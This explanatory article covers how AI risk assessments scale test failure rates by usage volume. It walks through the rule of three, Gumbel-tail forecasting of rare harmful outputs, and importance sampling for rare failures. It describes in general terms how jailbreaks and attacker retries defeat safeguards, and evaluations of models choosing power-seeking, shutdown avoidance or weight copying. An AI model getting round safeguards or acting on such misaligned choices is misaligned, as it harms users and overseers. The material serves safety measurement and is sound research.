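# How AI risk assessments account for the scale of use

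## How usage volume enters an AI risk estimate

An AI risk assessment estimates how much harm an AI model could do, usually before the model is released. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini test each new model for unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon or responding badly to a suicidal teenager. They publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that also describes its safeguards. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that an evaluation might run on thousands of examples, while a released model might process billions of queries a day. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, can therefore fail in all of several thousand trials and still succeed at least once in a million real attempts.

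A test yields a rate. To estimate the amount of harm from that rate, an assessor also needs the usage volume, which is how much people use the model in a given period. Assessors can count it in users, conversations, queries or agent actions. An agent action is one step that an AI agent takes in the world, such as running a command or sending a message.

### The basic product

The simplest estimate multiplies three factors:

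expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is the part of the usage volume in which a particular harm could occur. For bad advice on self-harm, it is the number of conversations that touch on self-harm, a small fraction of all conversations. The failure rate is the share of those conversations in which the model gives bad advice. Severity is the average harm per failure, measured in dollars, injuries, deaths or another unit the assessor chooses.

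Most published safety tests supply only the middle factor. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on a pass-or-fail proportion. They then worked out what happens when exposure comes in. On one benchmark Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests involving violence or extremism. Those look like much the same result. But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot exchanges, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violence or extremism 0.79%. Multiplying the share of requests not refused by the share of queries gives 1.15% of all traffic for sexual content and 0.12% for violence, a tenfold difference that the refusal rates hide. (These are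 the values in the paper's appendix. A table in its main text has the two categories' results switched.)

The exercise has weaknesses, some of which the researchers admit. WildChat is not a random sample of any provider's users. A reply can also be harmless without being a refusal. For example, answering a question about self-harm with care is better than declining to discuss it.

A second example from Yu and colleagues avoids that problem by grading the quality of the answers. It starts from an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice, then multiplies by an assumed number of interactions a month, each product's share of users, and the prevalence of each kind of crisis. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave substandard answers in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential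 harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, a difference that the failure rates alone would not show. The whole difference comes from exposure, since the estimate gives the OpenAI model 46,200 such interactions a month and the Anthropic model 2,300. Yu and colleagues present these interactions as possible exposure, not as observed traffic or clinical harm.

Severity is the hardest factor to include in a formula that multiplies its terms, because the formula treats the thousandth failure as being as bad as the first. The same researchers note that doubling the failure rate on extremist prompts may cause far more than twice the harm, because some harms spread from person to person.

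### The unit changes the answer

Suppose a chatbot has a billion monthly users, each of whom holds 30 conversations a month of ten messages each, and one message in a million draws a harmful reply. The failure rate is then 1 in a million per message, about 1 in 100,000 per conversation and about 3 in 10,000 per user per month. All three rates describe the same 300,000 failures a month. A company could truthfully publish any of them, but the per-message rate sounds much more reassuring than the per-user rate.

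Mixing units produces errors. An assessor who multiplies the per-conversation rate by the number of messages gets 3 million failures, ten times the correct figure of 300,000. Multiplying the per-message rate by the number of conversations gives 30,000, which is a more dangerous error because the result is reassuring. A count of failures also doesn't show how many people they affect. The 300,000 failures could mean one bad answer for each of 300,000 users, or a hundred for each of 3,000 vulnerable users. Conversations are a poor unit for agents, since a single request may set off hundreds of actions, any of which could delete a file or leak a password.

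Providers also report volume in different units. OpenAI reports weekly ChatGPT users, most recently at a press briefing in early December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The most recent official count of daily messages appears to date from mid-2025 and comes from an analysis by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, which United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day* gives the earlier figure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports monthly users of the Gemini app and the number of tokens (fragments of words) that outside software sends and receives through its programming interface (API). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives both figures for the last five quarters.

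| Unit | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, weekly users | over 900 million (February 2026) | about 1.2 billion (December 2026) | about a third in nine months | Faisal |
| ChatGPT, prompts a day | about 1 billion (seven months before) | over 2.5 billion (July 2025) | 2.5 times in seven months | Tom's Guide |
| Gemini app, monthly users | 650 million (third quarter of 2025) | over 1 billion (October 2026) | 54% in a year | Rijo |
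| Google's models, API tokens a minute | 7 billion (third quarter of 2025) | nearly 32 billion (October 2026) | more than four times in a year | Rijo |

Google's two rows cover the same twelve months, but an assessor who tracked users would have raised the volume estimate by half, while one who tracked API tokens would have more than quadrupled it. Counts of users miss changes in how much each person uses the product. Google (2025), the company's account of its third quarter that year, reports that queries in the Gemini app had tripled in three months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

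Anyone who wants ChatGPT's present daily volume has to extrapolate from mid-2025, when more than 700 million weekly users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 3.6 each. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion a day, and the real figure is higher if use per person has kept growing. Market share is also an unstable guide. Rijo quotes figures from the measurement firm Comscore that put Gemini's share of American prompts across seven assistants at 17% in January 2026 and 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error.

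### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Write p for the failure rate and N for the number of conversations in which the failure could occur. The expected number of failures is

pN

and, if the conversations are independent of one another, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

The second formula subtracts the probability of no failures from 1. Each conversation avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so all N do with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The approximation with e holds when p is small.

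Suppose a model fails on average once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations then has a 99% chance of finding no failures. The chance of at least one failure is about 63% across a million conversations and about 95% across three million. At a billion conversations a day, there are about 1,000 failures daily. The appropriate measure depends on the harm. For bad advice or leaked personal details, assessors need the expected number of failures, pN (the failure rate times the number of conversations), because each further failure hurts another person. For a failure so grave that one instance would be a disaster, they need the chance of at least one, which at this failure rate approaches certainty well within a day for a large provider.

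The expected number of failures, pN, holds under almost any dependence between conversations, provided p is the true average failure rate over the traffic in question. The at-least-one formula, however, assumes that conversations fail independently. For example, a faulty update might reach users on one day in a thousand and cause 1% of that day's conversations to go wrong, with no failures on other days. The average failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. For a service with a million conversations a day, pN gives ten failures a day, which is right as a long-run average. The at-least-one formula gives a 99.995% chance of at least one failure on any given day, but the true chance is 0.1%, with 10,000 failures on the day the update goes out.

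Real deployments have several such common causes. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so all copies share the same blind spots. A user who discovers a working jailbreak may post it, and thousands of others can use it the same day. People who meet a refusal reword the request and try again, so their second query is not independent of the first. Rewording also raises p itself, because attackers look for the queries on which the model is weakest. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers have tried to forecast failures at scale from the riskiest queries in a small test instead of from the average.

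### What a clean test leaves open

Assessors seldom know p. For the most serious behaviours, they often have a test with no failures, but that doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. Statisticians have a standard correction, the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is the value of p at which n trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives pn ≈ 3.

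If a developer runs 100,000 test conversations and sees no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 100,000 conversations, at 95% confidence. At a billion conversations a day, a plausible round number for the largest services, that is up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot distinguish between these cases. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion test conversations without a failure. For 99% confidence, an assessor would use about 4.6 in place of the 3.

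Even this bound is favorable to the developer, because it assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, that they are independent, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles. A lack of independence can raise it far more. A developer may produce 100,000 test conversations by having a model fill in 200 templates. If conversations from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the test is closer to 200 independent trials, and the bound moves from 3 in 100,000 towards 3 in 200. The size of a test set is the figure a developer is most likely to publish, but readers can learn little from it unless they also know how varied the set was.

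### Whose use counts, and compared with what

Many harms grow with total use. Each additional conversation about medicine could produce wrong advice about a dose, whoever the user is. Other harms require someone who intends them. A biological attack, for example, requires a threat actor, meaning a person or group that would try to cause serious harm with or without AI. A hundred million new users who want help with homework add almost nothing to that danger, so multiplying a jailbreak success rate by all of a provider's traffic would give a huge but meaningless number.

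For deliberate misuse, the exposure is the number of attackers, which is harder to count than the number of users. If safeguards fail with probability p on each attempt, an attacker who makes k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and a thousand attempts, success is almost certain. Halving p to 0.5% still leaves the attacker a chance of more than 99%, so it removes almost none of the risk from this attacker, whereas the same improvement would halve the number of ordinary users who receive bad medical advice. Total volume still affects misuse risk indirectly, through detection. At a billion conversations a day, a filter that wrongly flags one in a thousand will flag a million, and the few real attackers have to be found among those false alarms.

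Once assessors have a figure for harm, they must choose what to compare it with. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, and writers use two different baselines. One is a world without AI, in which the user would have searched the web, gone to a library or asked a friend. The other is the current world, which includes other developers' models.

Usage volume affects these two comparisons differently. Suppose again that a new model has a billion conversations a day and one failure per million, so 1,000 failures a day. Compared with a world without AI, the marginal risk is those 1,000 failures minus whatever harm the same people would have suffered from other sources. Now suppose that nine-tenths of the conversations would otherwise have gone to a rival model with the same failure rate. The new model then adds only 100 failures a day, because the other 900 would have happened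 anyway with the rival. If the rival had a higher failure rate, the marginal risk could be negative.

Both figures are legitimate, but if an assessment reports "marginal risk" without naming its comparison, readers can't tell which figure it means. The comparison with rivals can also miss an increase in total failures. Ten developers with similar models can each correctly show that withdrawing their own product would change little, even as total failures across the ten rise with total use. Absolute risk, the total with nothing subtracted, does include that increase.

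### A worked estimate from benchmark to dollars

Few published calculations go all the way from a benchmark score to an estimate of harm. Yu and colleagues provide one, estimating how much legal liability a chatbot might incur in a year for reproducing copyrighted text. Their calculation follows the tradition of Fermi estimates, which multiply rough factors to get the right order of magnitude.

The researchers start with a medium-sized platform that has 1,000 daily users, each making ten queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year. In WildChat, 9,845 of 1,039,785 queries, about 1%, followed a well-known jailbreak pattern, which would mean about 36,500 a year on the platform. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6% of copyright requests that used human-written jailbreaks, so about 220 of the 36,500 would succeed. To estimate how many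 of those would lead to a lawsuit or a payment, the researchers divide the 3,944 federal copyright cases filed in a year by roughly two million takedown notices and get 0.2%, which leaves less than half a case a year. With typical statutory damages of $31,591, that comes to about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest order of magnitude, $10,000.

They call the result illustrative. No figure exists for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they use the share of all jailbreaks instead. They acknowledge that this overstates the risk, because most jailbreaks don't concern copyright, but also understates it, because people can ask for a paywalled article without a jailbreak. They also say the values depend heavily on the application, its users and the local law. With damages at the high end of past awards, $2.9 million, or with a million daily users, the estimate rises by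 two to three orders of magnitude.

The 0.2% takedown ratio is probably too high, because it is based on infringements that a rights holder has already noticed, and most text in a private chat reaches no rights holder. The damages figure is too low. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which describes a typical award, but an expected loss requires the ordinary mean, which a few huge awards pull up. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, as the paper's cutpoints suggest, the ordinary mean is about thirteen times larger, near $400,000.

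Another objection, which Yu and colleagues take from the systems-safety researcher Roel Dobbe, applies to the whole method. It holds that AI failures arise from interactions between people, institutions and software, and that multiplying component probabilities may give false assurance. Yu and colleagues answer that nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty, and that engineers in those fields still use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the dominant factors, then add safety margins. That seems right for this kind of calculation, which is useful because it states each assumption openly, so others can dispute it.

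The assumption most open to dispute is the figure of a thousand daily users. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, the same formula gives a liability of about $2.5 billion a year instead of $10,000, with the same model and benchmark score. The researchers recommend treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds and adding margins for gaps in coverage, differences between test and real queries, and unstable model behaviour. They do not list a margin for growth in use, although traffic through Google's API more than quadrupled in one year.

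## Predicting rare failures at volumes far above the test

A test in which a model never misbehaves can still show how likely it was to do so. Two prompts may both draw only refusals during the test, even though one would draw a harmful reply once in ten thousand attempts and the other once in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind the Anthropic summary cited above, uses such differences to forecast failures at volumes far above the test. Its method is based on the elicitation probability, which is the chance that any one response to a given query shows a specified unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries. The method tracks how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries rises.

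### From a thousand queries to a million

The developer starts with m test queries and estimates the elicitation probability p of each. The developer can do this directly by sampling many replies to each query and counting the bad ones. Jones and colleagues mostly use a method that needs less compute. They pick one harmful sentence and compute the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the network.

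Each probability then becomes an elicitation score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score approaches minus infinity as p approaches 0 and plus infinity as p approaches 1, so any extrapolated score converts back into a valid probability. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour scores −2.63, and one with an even chance scores 0.37.

Next, the developer keeps the ten highest scores. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score and 10/1,000 at the tenth highest. Least-squares regression gives a straight line through the ten points:

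log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. To forecast for n queries, the developer looks for the score that one query in n exceeds, so S = 1/n, and solves for it:

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints this line with the sign of b reversed.) Inverting the transformation gives the corresponding elicitation probability, Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))). This makes −log Q_p(n) a power law in n, so each tenfold rise in n multiplies it by the same factor, which is less than 1.

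As an invented example, suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the tenth riskiest has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If, for simplicity, the line is fitted to those two points alone, a is about −8.0 and b is about −27.9. Each tenfold rise in volume then multiplies the exponent of the probability by 0.75.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability that one query in this number exceeds |
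|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | −1.1 | 1 in 12 |

Small errors in the test can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest test query's measured risk had been about three times higher, at 10^−5.5, the forecast for a million queries would have risen from 1 in 340 to 1 in 61. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect, but Anthropic's researchers still list sensitivity to the particular test set among the method's limits.

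### Why the tail might be a straight line

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution at all, the distribution belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, the reverse Weibull family covers quantities with a hard upper limit, and the Gumbel family covers much of what lies between. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

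S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x−μ)/β) when x is large

Taking logarithms gives log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β, which is the straight line above with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. This is why the paper calls its procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

The theorem doesn't determine which family the elicitation scores belong to. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power used to train it rises. Trying more queries and keeping the worst is a crude kind of optimisation, so the worst query might improve in the same way. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but evidence that it fits has to come from experiments.

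The method also needs the logarithm of S to be already close to a straight line at the depth the test reaches, which belonging to the Gumbel family doesn't guarantee. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that the maxima of a normal distribution also converge to a Gumbel distribution, yet the logarithm of its S falls roughly as −x²/2, which is a curve. A straight line fitted to part of that curve will overshoot it further out. A test of a thousand queries may not reach deep enough to show whether the tail is close enough to straight.

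### Three forecasts from one line

Anthropic's researchers derive three quantities from the fitted tail:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast for it is Q_p(n).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5. The forecast is 1/n′, where n′ is the volume at which Q_p(n′) = τ.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when each of the n queries gets a single reply, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The forecast comes from drawing n elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for the ordinary queries and the fitted line for the extreme ones.

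Worst-query risk describes the threat from an attacker who finds an effective prompt and repeats it. Aggregate risk is closer to ordinary use, and it can be high even when no single query is dangerous. In the invented example, summing the elicitation probabilities along the line gives an expected 0.03 failures in a million queries, ten times the contribution of a query at the 1-in-340 level. For a billion queries, the expected number is about 30. The rule of three, applied to the same 1,000 clean replies, could only have put the upper limit for a billion queries at three million failures.

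Schwarzer and Niekum note that even when the line is exactly right, the worst of n queries exceeds Q_p(n) about 63% of the time, because the chance that all n stay below it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. An assessor who wants a figure that real use will exceed only 5% of the time can read the line at 20n. In the example, this raises the estimate for a million queries from 1 in 340 to 1 in 55.

The n in these formulas counts queries drawn from the same source as the test. If every test query tries to extract one weapon recipe, n is the number of such attempts in deployment, not the provider's total traffic. A meaningful forecast therefore requires an estimate of n, which measures exposure in the sense of the previous section.

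### How well the forecasts did

Anthropic's researchers based the misuse experiments on 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers removed any that gave away the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They divided the queries into test and deployment sets, made forecasts from the test set and checked them against the deployment set.

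The experiments on misaligned actions instead used 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. The experiments varied the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a business gives a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields.

For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p follows a log-normal distribution. This shows whether predictions based on the extreme queries are more accurate than those based on the average ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

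| What Jones and colleagues forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query, specific harmful output | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Frequency, specific harmful output | 100–1,000 | (a rate) | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, specific harmful output | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned answer | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
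| Frequency, misaligned answer | 100–1,000 | (a rate) | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail method has a smaller error than the log-normal fit in every row, and its errors are also safer because it underestimates risk less often. It underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal fit. When the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, its error on that forecast fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude, while the log-normal error barely changed.

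The absolute accuracy is less impressive. Anthropic's summary highlights that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the truth, but over all the misuse settings the figure was 72%. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses are harmless, since some of the probabilities were below 1 in 10^30, but an assessor can't know beforehand whether a miss will be harmless.

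The results for misaligned answers need a similar correction, because a forecast is only useful when testing has not already turned up a system prompt that makes the misaligned answer the more likely one. In the cases where it had not, the method's average absolute error was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal fit. This lead is much narrower than the one in Anthropic's summary, which reports errors of 0.05 and 0.12 across all cases.

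Another experiment came closer to how people use a chatbot. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 full replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key ingredient or step. In forecasts for up to 10,000 queries, the method's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the riskiest test query. When the riskiest test query had less than a 50% chance of producing such a detail but the riskiest deployment query had more, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

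These deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion spans six. Jones and colleagues argue that this needs only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has tested the extrapolation at that scale, which would require scoring roughly a billion queries.

### Why the forecast runs high, and when it runs low

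Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. They compare the forecast score with the highest score in a deployment set and split the difference into four parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. The top ten scores in any test depend partly on luck, and the fitting procedure turns that luck into a bias. It regresses log S on the scores and then inverts the line, which makes the predicted score rise too steeply with volume. The forecast is too high on average for nearly every setting a practitioner would choose, including a fit to ten points and a hundredfold extrapolation. With 44 test queries and 891 in deployment, the forecast on a straight tail is about right for a deployment 2.7 times as large as the real one. Schwarzer and Niekum derived exact corrections that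 remove this bias after they had run their experiments.

The forecast is higher if the tail of the distribution falls off faster than a straight line, and lower if it falls off more slowly.

The occupancy term is the dangerous one. It appears when deployment contains a rare and highly failure-prone kind of query that the test happened to miss. The ten points, and the line fitted to them, then reflect only the ordinary queries. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a newly posted jailbreak that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, in which case the test set would look clean and the fit could look excellent. A deployment of a million queries will contain about ten and produce about five failures, whereas the line in the invented example forecast 0.03.

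Forecasts based on real prompts can be too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum scored prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges, in five ways, and forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000. The average forecast was too high on four of the five scores. One likely reason is that some scores have a natural maximum, so the tail flattens while the forecast line keeps rising. The score closest to a safety failure was the probability that Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, begins its reply with an offensive word. For that score, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000, each time for a deployment ten times the size of the test. Forecasts therefore tend to be too high, but not consistently enough for a developer to rely on this as a safety margin.

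### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast. Because the fitted line depends on the model's risk scores, and those depend on its weights, the forecast error can itself serve as a training objective. Their forecastability loss is

L = Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

where j runs over the highest scores in a deployment set, those beyond the test's reach, and the weights wⱼ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. Each training step splits the queries afresh into a test part and a deployment part, since with a fixed split the model merely memorised it.

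Forecasts tend to be too high, so if the loss is used naively, the easiest way for training to make them accurate is to make the model worse. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block every update that would raise a query's risk score and penalise changes to the model's behaviour on its main task.

They tried this in two small settings, each built so that the test would usually miss the dangerous queries. In the password game, Qwen3-0.6B is given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most prompts are hand-written attempts to extract it, and a few are machine-optimised attacks that work far better. After training, the squared forecast error on passwords the model had never seen fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself shrank nearly eightfold. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to lower the same risks, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 20 and disturbed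 the model's ordinary behaviour over a hundred times more. Both methods greatly reduced the chance of leaking the password, by about the same amount.

The other setting was a simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid traps. About 0.15% of layouts were dense with traps, so a test of roughly a hundred layouts usually contained none, while a deployment of two thousand contained about three. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than supervised fine-tuning, which reduced it by a factor of 15. After a simple correction to the forecasts, the factors rose to 52 for the new method and 26 for supervised fine-tuning. The agent's worst-case shortfall from the best possible score fell to less than a third of its previous value.

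Part of the gain in the password game has little to do with predictability. Training that lowers every risk score also brings the scores closer together, which reduces the errors whatever the shape of the tail. In later runs on a harder version of the game, the method cut the squared error 185-fold, but on a diagnostic that discounts this narrowing, the trained model's forecast was five times worse than the original's. When two further constraints kept the scores near their original level and spread, the improvement was 4.4-fold, or 3.5-fold after the discount. On real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, the same constraints gave an improvement of about 3.2-fold on either measure. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count an earlier attempt on such prompts as evidence, because it damaged the models so badly that they answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks.

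So the idea works modestly on small models when the training queries include the rare dangerous kind, but it offers no protection against kinds of dangerous query that nobody thought to include.

### Measuring the risk of a single prompt

The Gumbel-tail method requires elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of computation to measure for full replies. Jones and colleagues avoided most of that computation by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous advice in many different wordings. Other researchers have studied the narrower problem of how often one fixed prompt leads to failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats this problem and forecasting across queries as complementary, with the latter suited to predicting when failures will emerge at scale.

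*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early comparison of methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. In small models that always choose the most likely next word, searching for inputs that trigger the rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, and both did better than plain sampling.

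In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show why plain sampling misleads. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

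To measure such rates cheaply, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. The copy produces harmful replies often, and each one counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P_original(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled replies, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a language-model judge rates reply xᵢ harmful and 0 if not. A harmful reply that the unsafe copy is a thousand times more likely to write than the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average is correct for any copy that can produce every reply the original can, but it is noisy if the two differ too much. The researchers therefore blend the copy with the original and switch to the original alone after the opening words. With 500 samples they can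 estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples from the original would contain no failure 95% of the time.

In the post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also start from a less safe copy of the model, but they blend its next-word scores with the original's in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate.

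*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique from statistical physics, to build a long chain of completions, each a variation on the last, and steer it towards extreme ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and keeps shifting the sampling effort towards half-written replies that look likely to end in failure.

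| Method | Reported gain over plain sampling | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 10–20 times fewer samples | Harmful requests on five open models; flattery and invented facts on two |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Up to 30 times fewer samples | Harmful requests on Qwen 3 4B |
| Dorman and colleagues | 8 million samples reach outputs estimated at 1 in 100 trillion | Readability of text from a model trained on children's stories |
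| Liu and colleagues | Better efficiency and reliability | Safety tasks on small and large models |

The papers measure their gains in different ways. Angell and colleagues compare their estimates with brute-force rates from 10,000 samples, which can confirm a probability of 1 in 1,000 but not the values near 1 in a trillion that the method also produces. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with no failure in 100 attempts and scored how well each method picked out the ones that failed at least once in 100,000. This score depends only on how a method ranks the prompts. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would score just as well, so the 30-fold figure doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. Dorman and colleagues reach by far the rarest events, but they test for readability, which a formula can measure exactly, unlike harm.

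Steering a model also requires its weights, so an outside assessor could not use Angell and colleagues' method on a commercial chatbot without the developer's help. Pernice and Aranguri's method needs a second model in which the failure is common, and their straight-line relationship may not hold elsewhere. Schwarzer and Niekum raise the more basic problem that importance sampling needs an altered model that covers every way of failing, and building one generally requires the knowledge that the test was supposed to supply. If the altered model hardly ever produces one type of harmful reply, a few hundred samples will contain none of it, and the estimate will usually be too low with no sign that anything is missing.

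### When deployment queries differ from test queries

All of these estimates depend on the queries used to make them. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications as models improve. Pernice and Aranguri add that the power law may describe the spread of prompts in a dataset more than it describes the model. If so, a different set of prompts could give a different line for the same model.

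Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

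One proposed method is to estimate the probability of failure for many wordings and forecast from the whole set. Its forecasts of the worst query matched the held-out data well. However, the test was easy because the held-out set was little more than twice the size of the set used for forecasting, and a random split of rewordings puts versions of the same request in both sets.

A developer can narrow the gap between test and deployment queries by drawing test queries from earlier users' conversations, and can allow for some of the remaining mismatch by forecasting for a higher volume. Suppose an assessor believes that high-risk queries will be at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum show that forecasting for ρn queries instead of n offsets the extra under-prediction that the mismatch would cause. For example, an assessor who expects attackers to make the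 worst queries ten times as common would forecast for ten times the volume. The resulting forecast may be much too high, and it is still not a guaranteed upper bound. The method also requires ρ to be finite, and ρ is infinite for a jailbreak that nobody had invented when the developer ran the test.

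## Estimating failure rates from real conversations before release

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot can draw its test queries from the conversations people had with the previous model. OpenAI published a method based on this idea, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026). The method counts failures in a large ordinary sample and uses the proportion as the forecast, whereas the forecasts in the previous section extrapolate from the riskiest queries.

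### How the simulation works

1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has stripped out names and other identifying details.
2. For each message, the developer keeps the conversation up to that point and deletes everything after it, including the old model's reply.
3. The candidate model writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet, and the developer adds any it finds to the list of behaviours to track.
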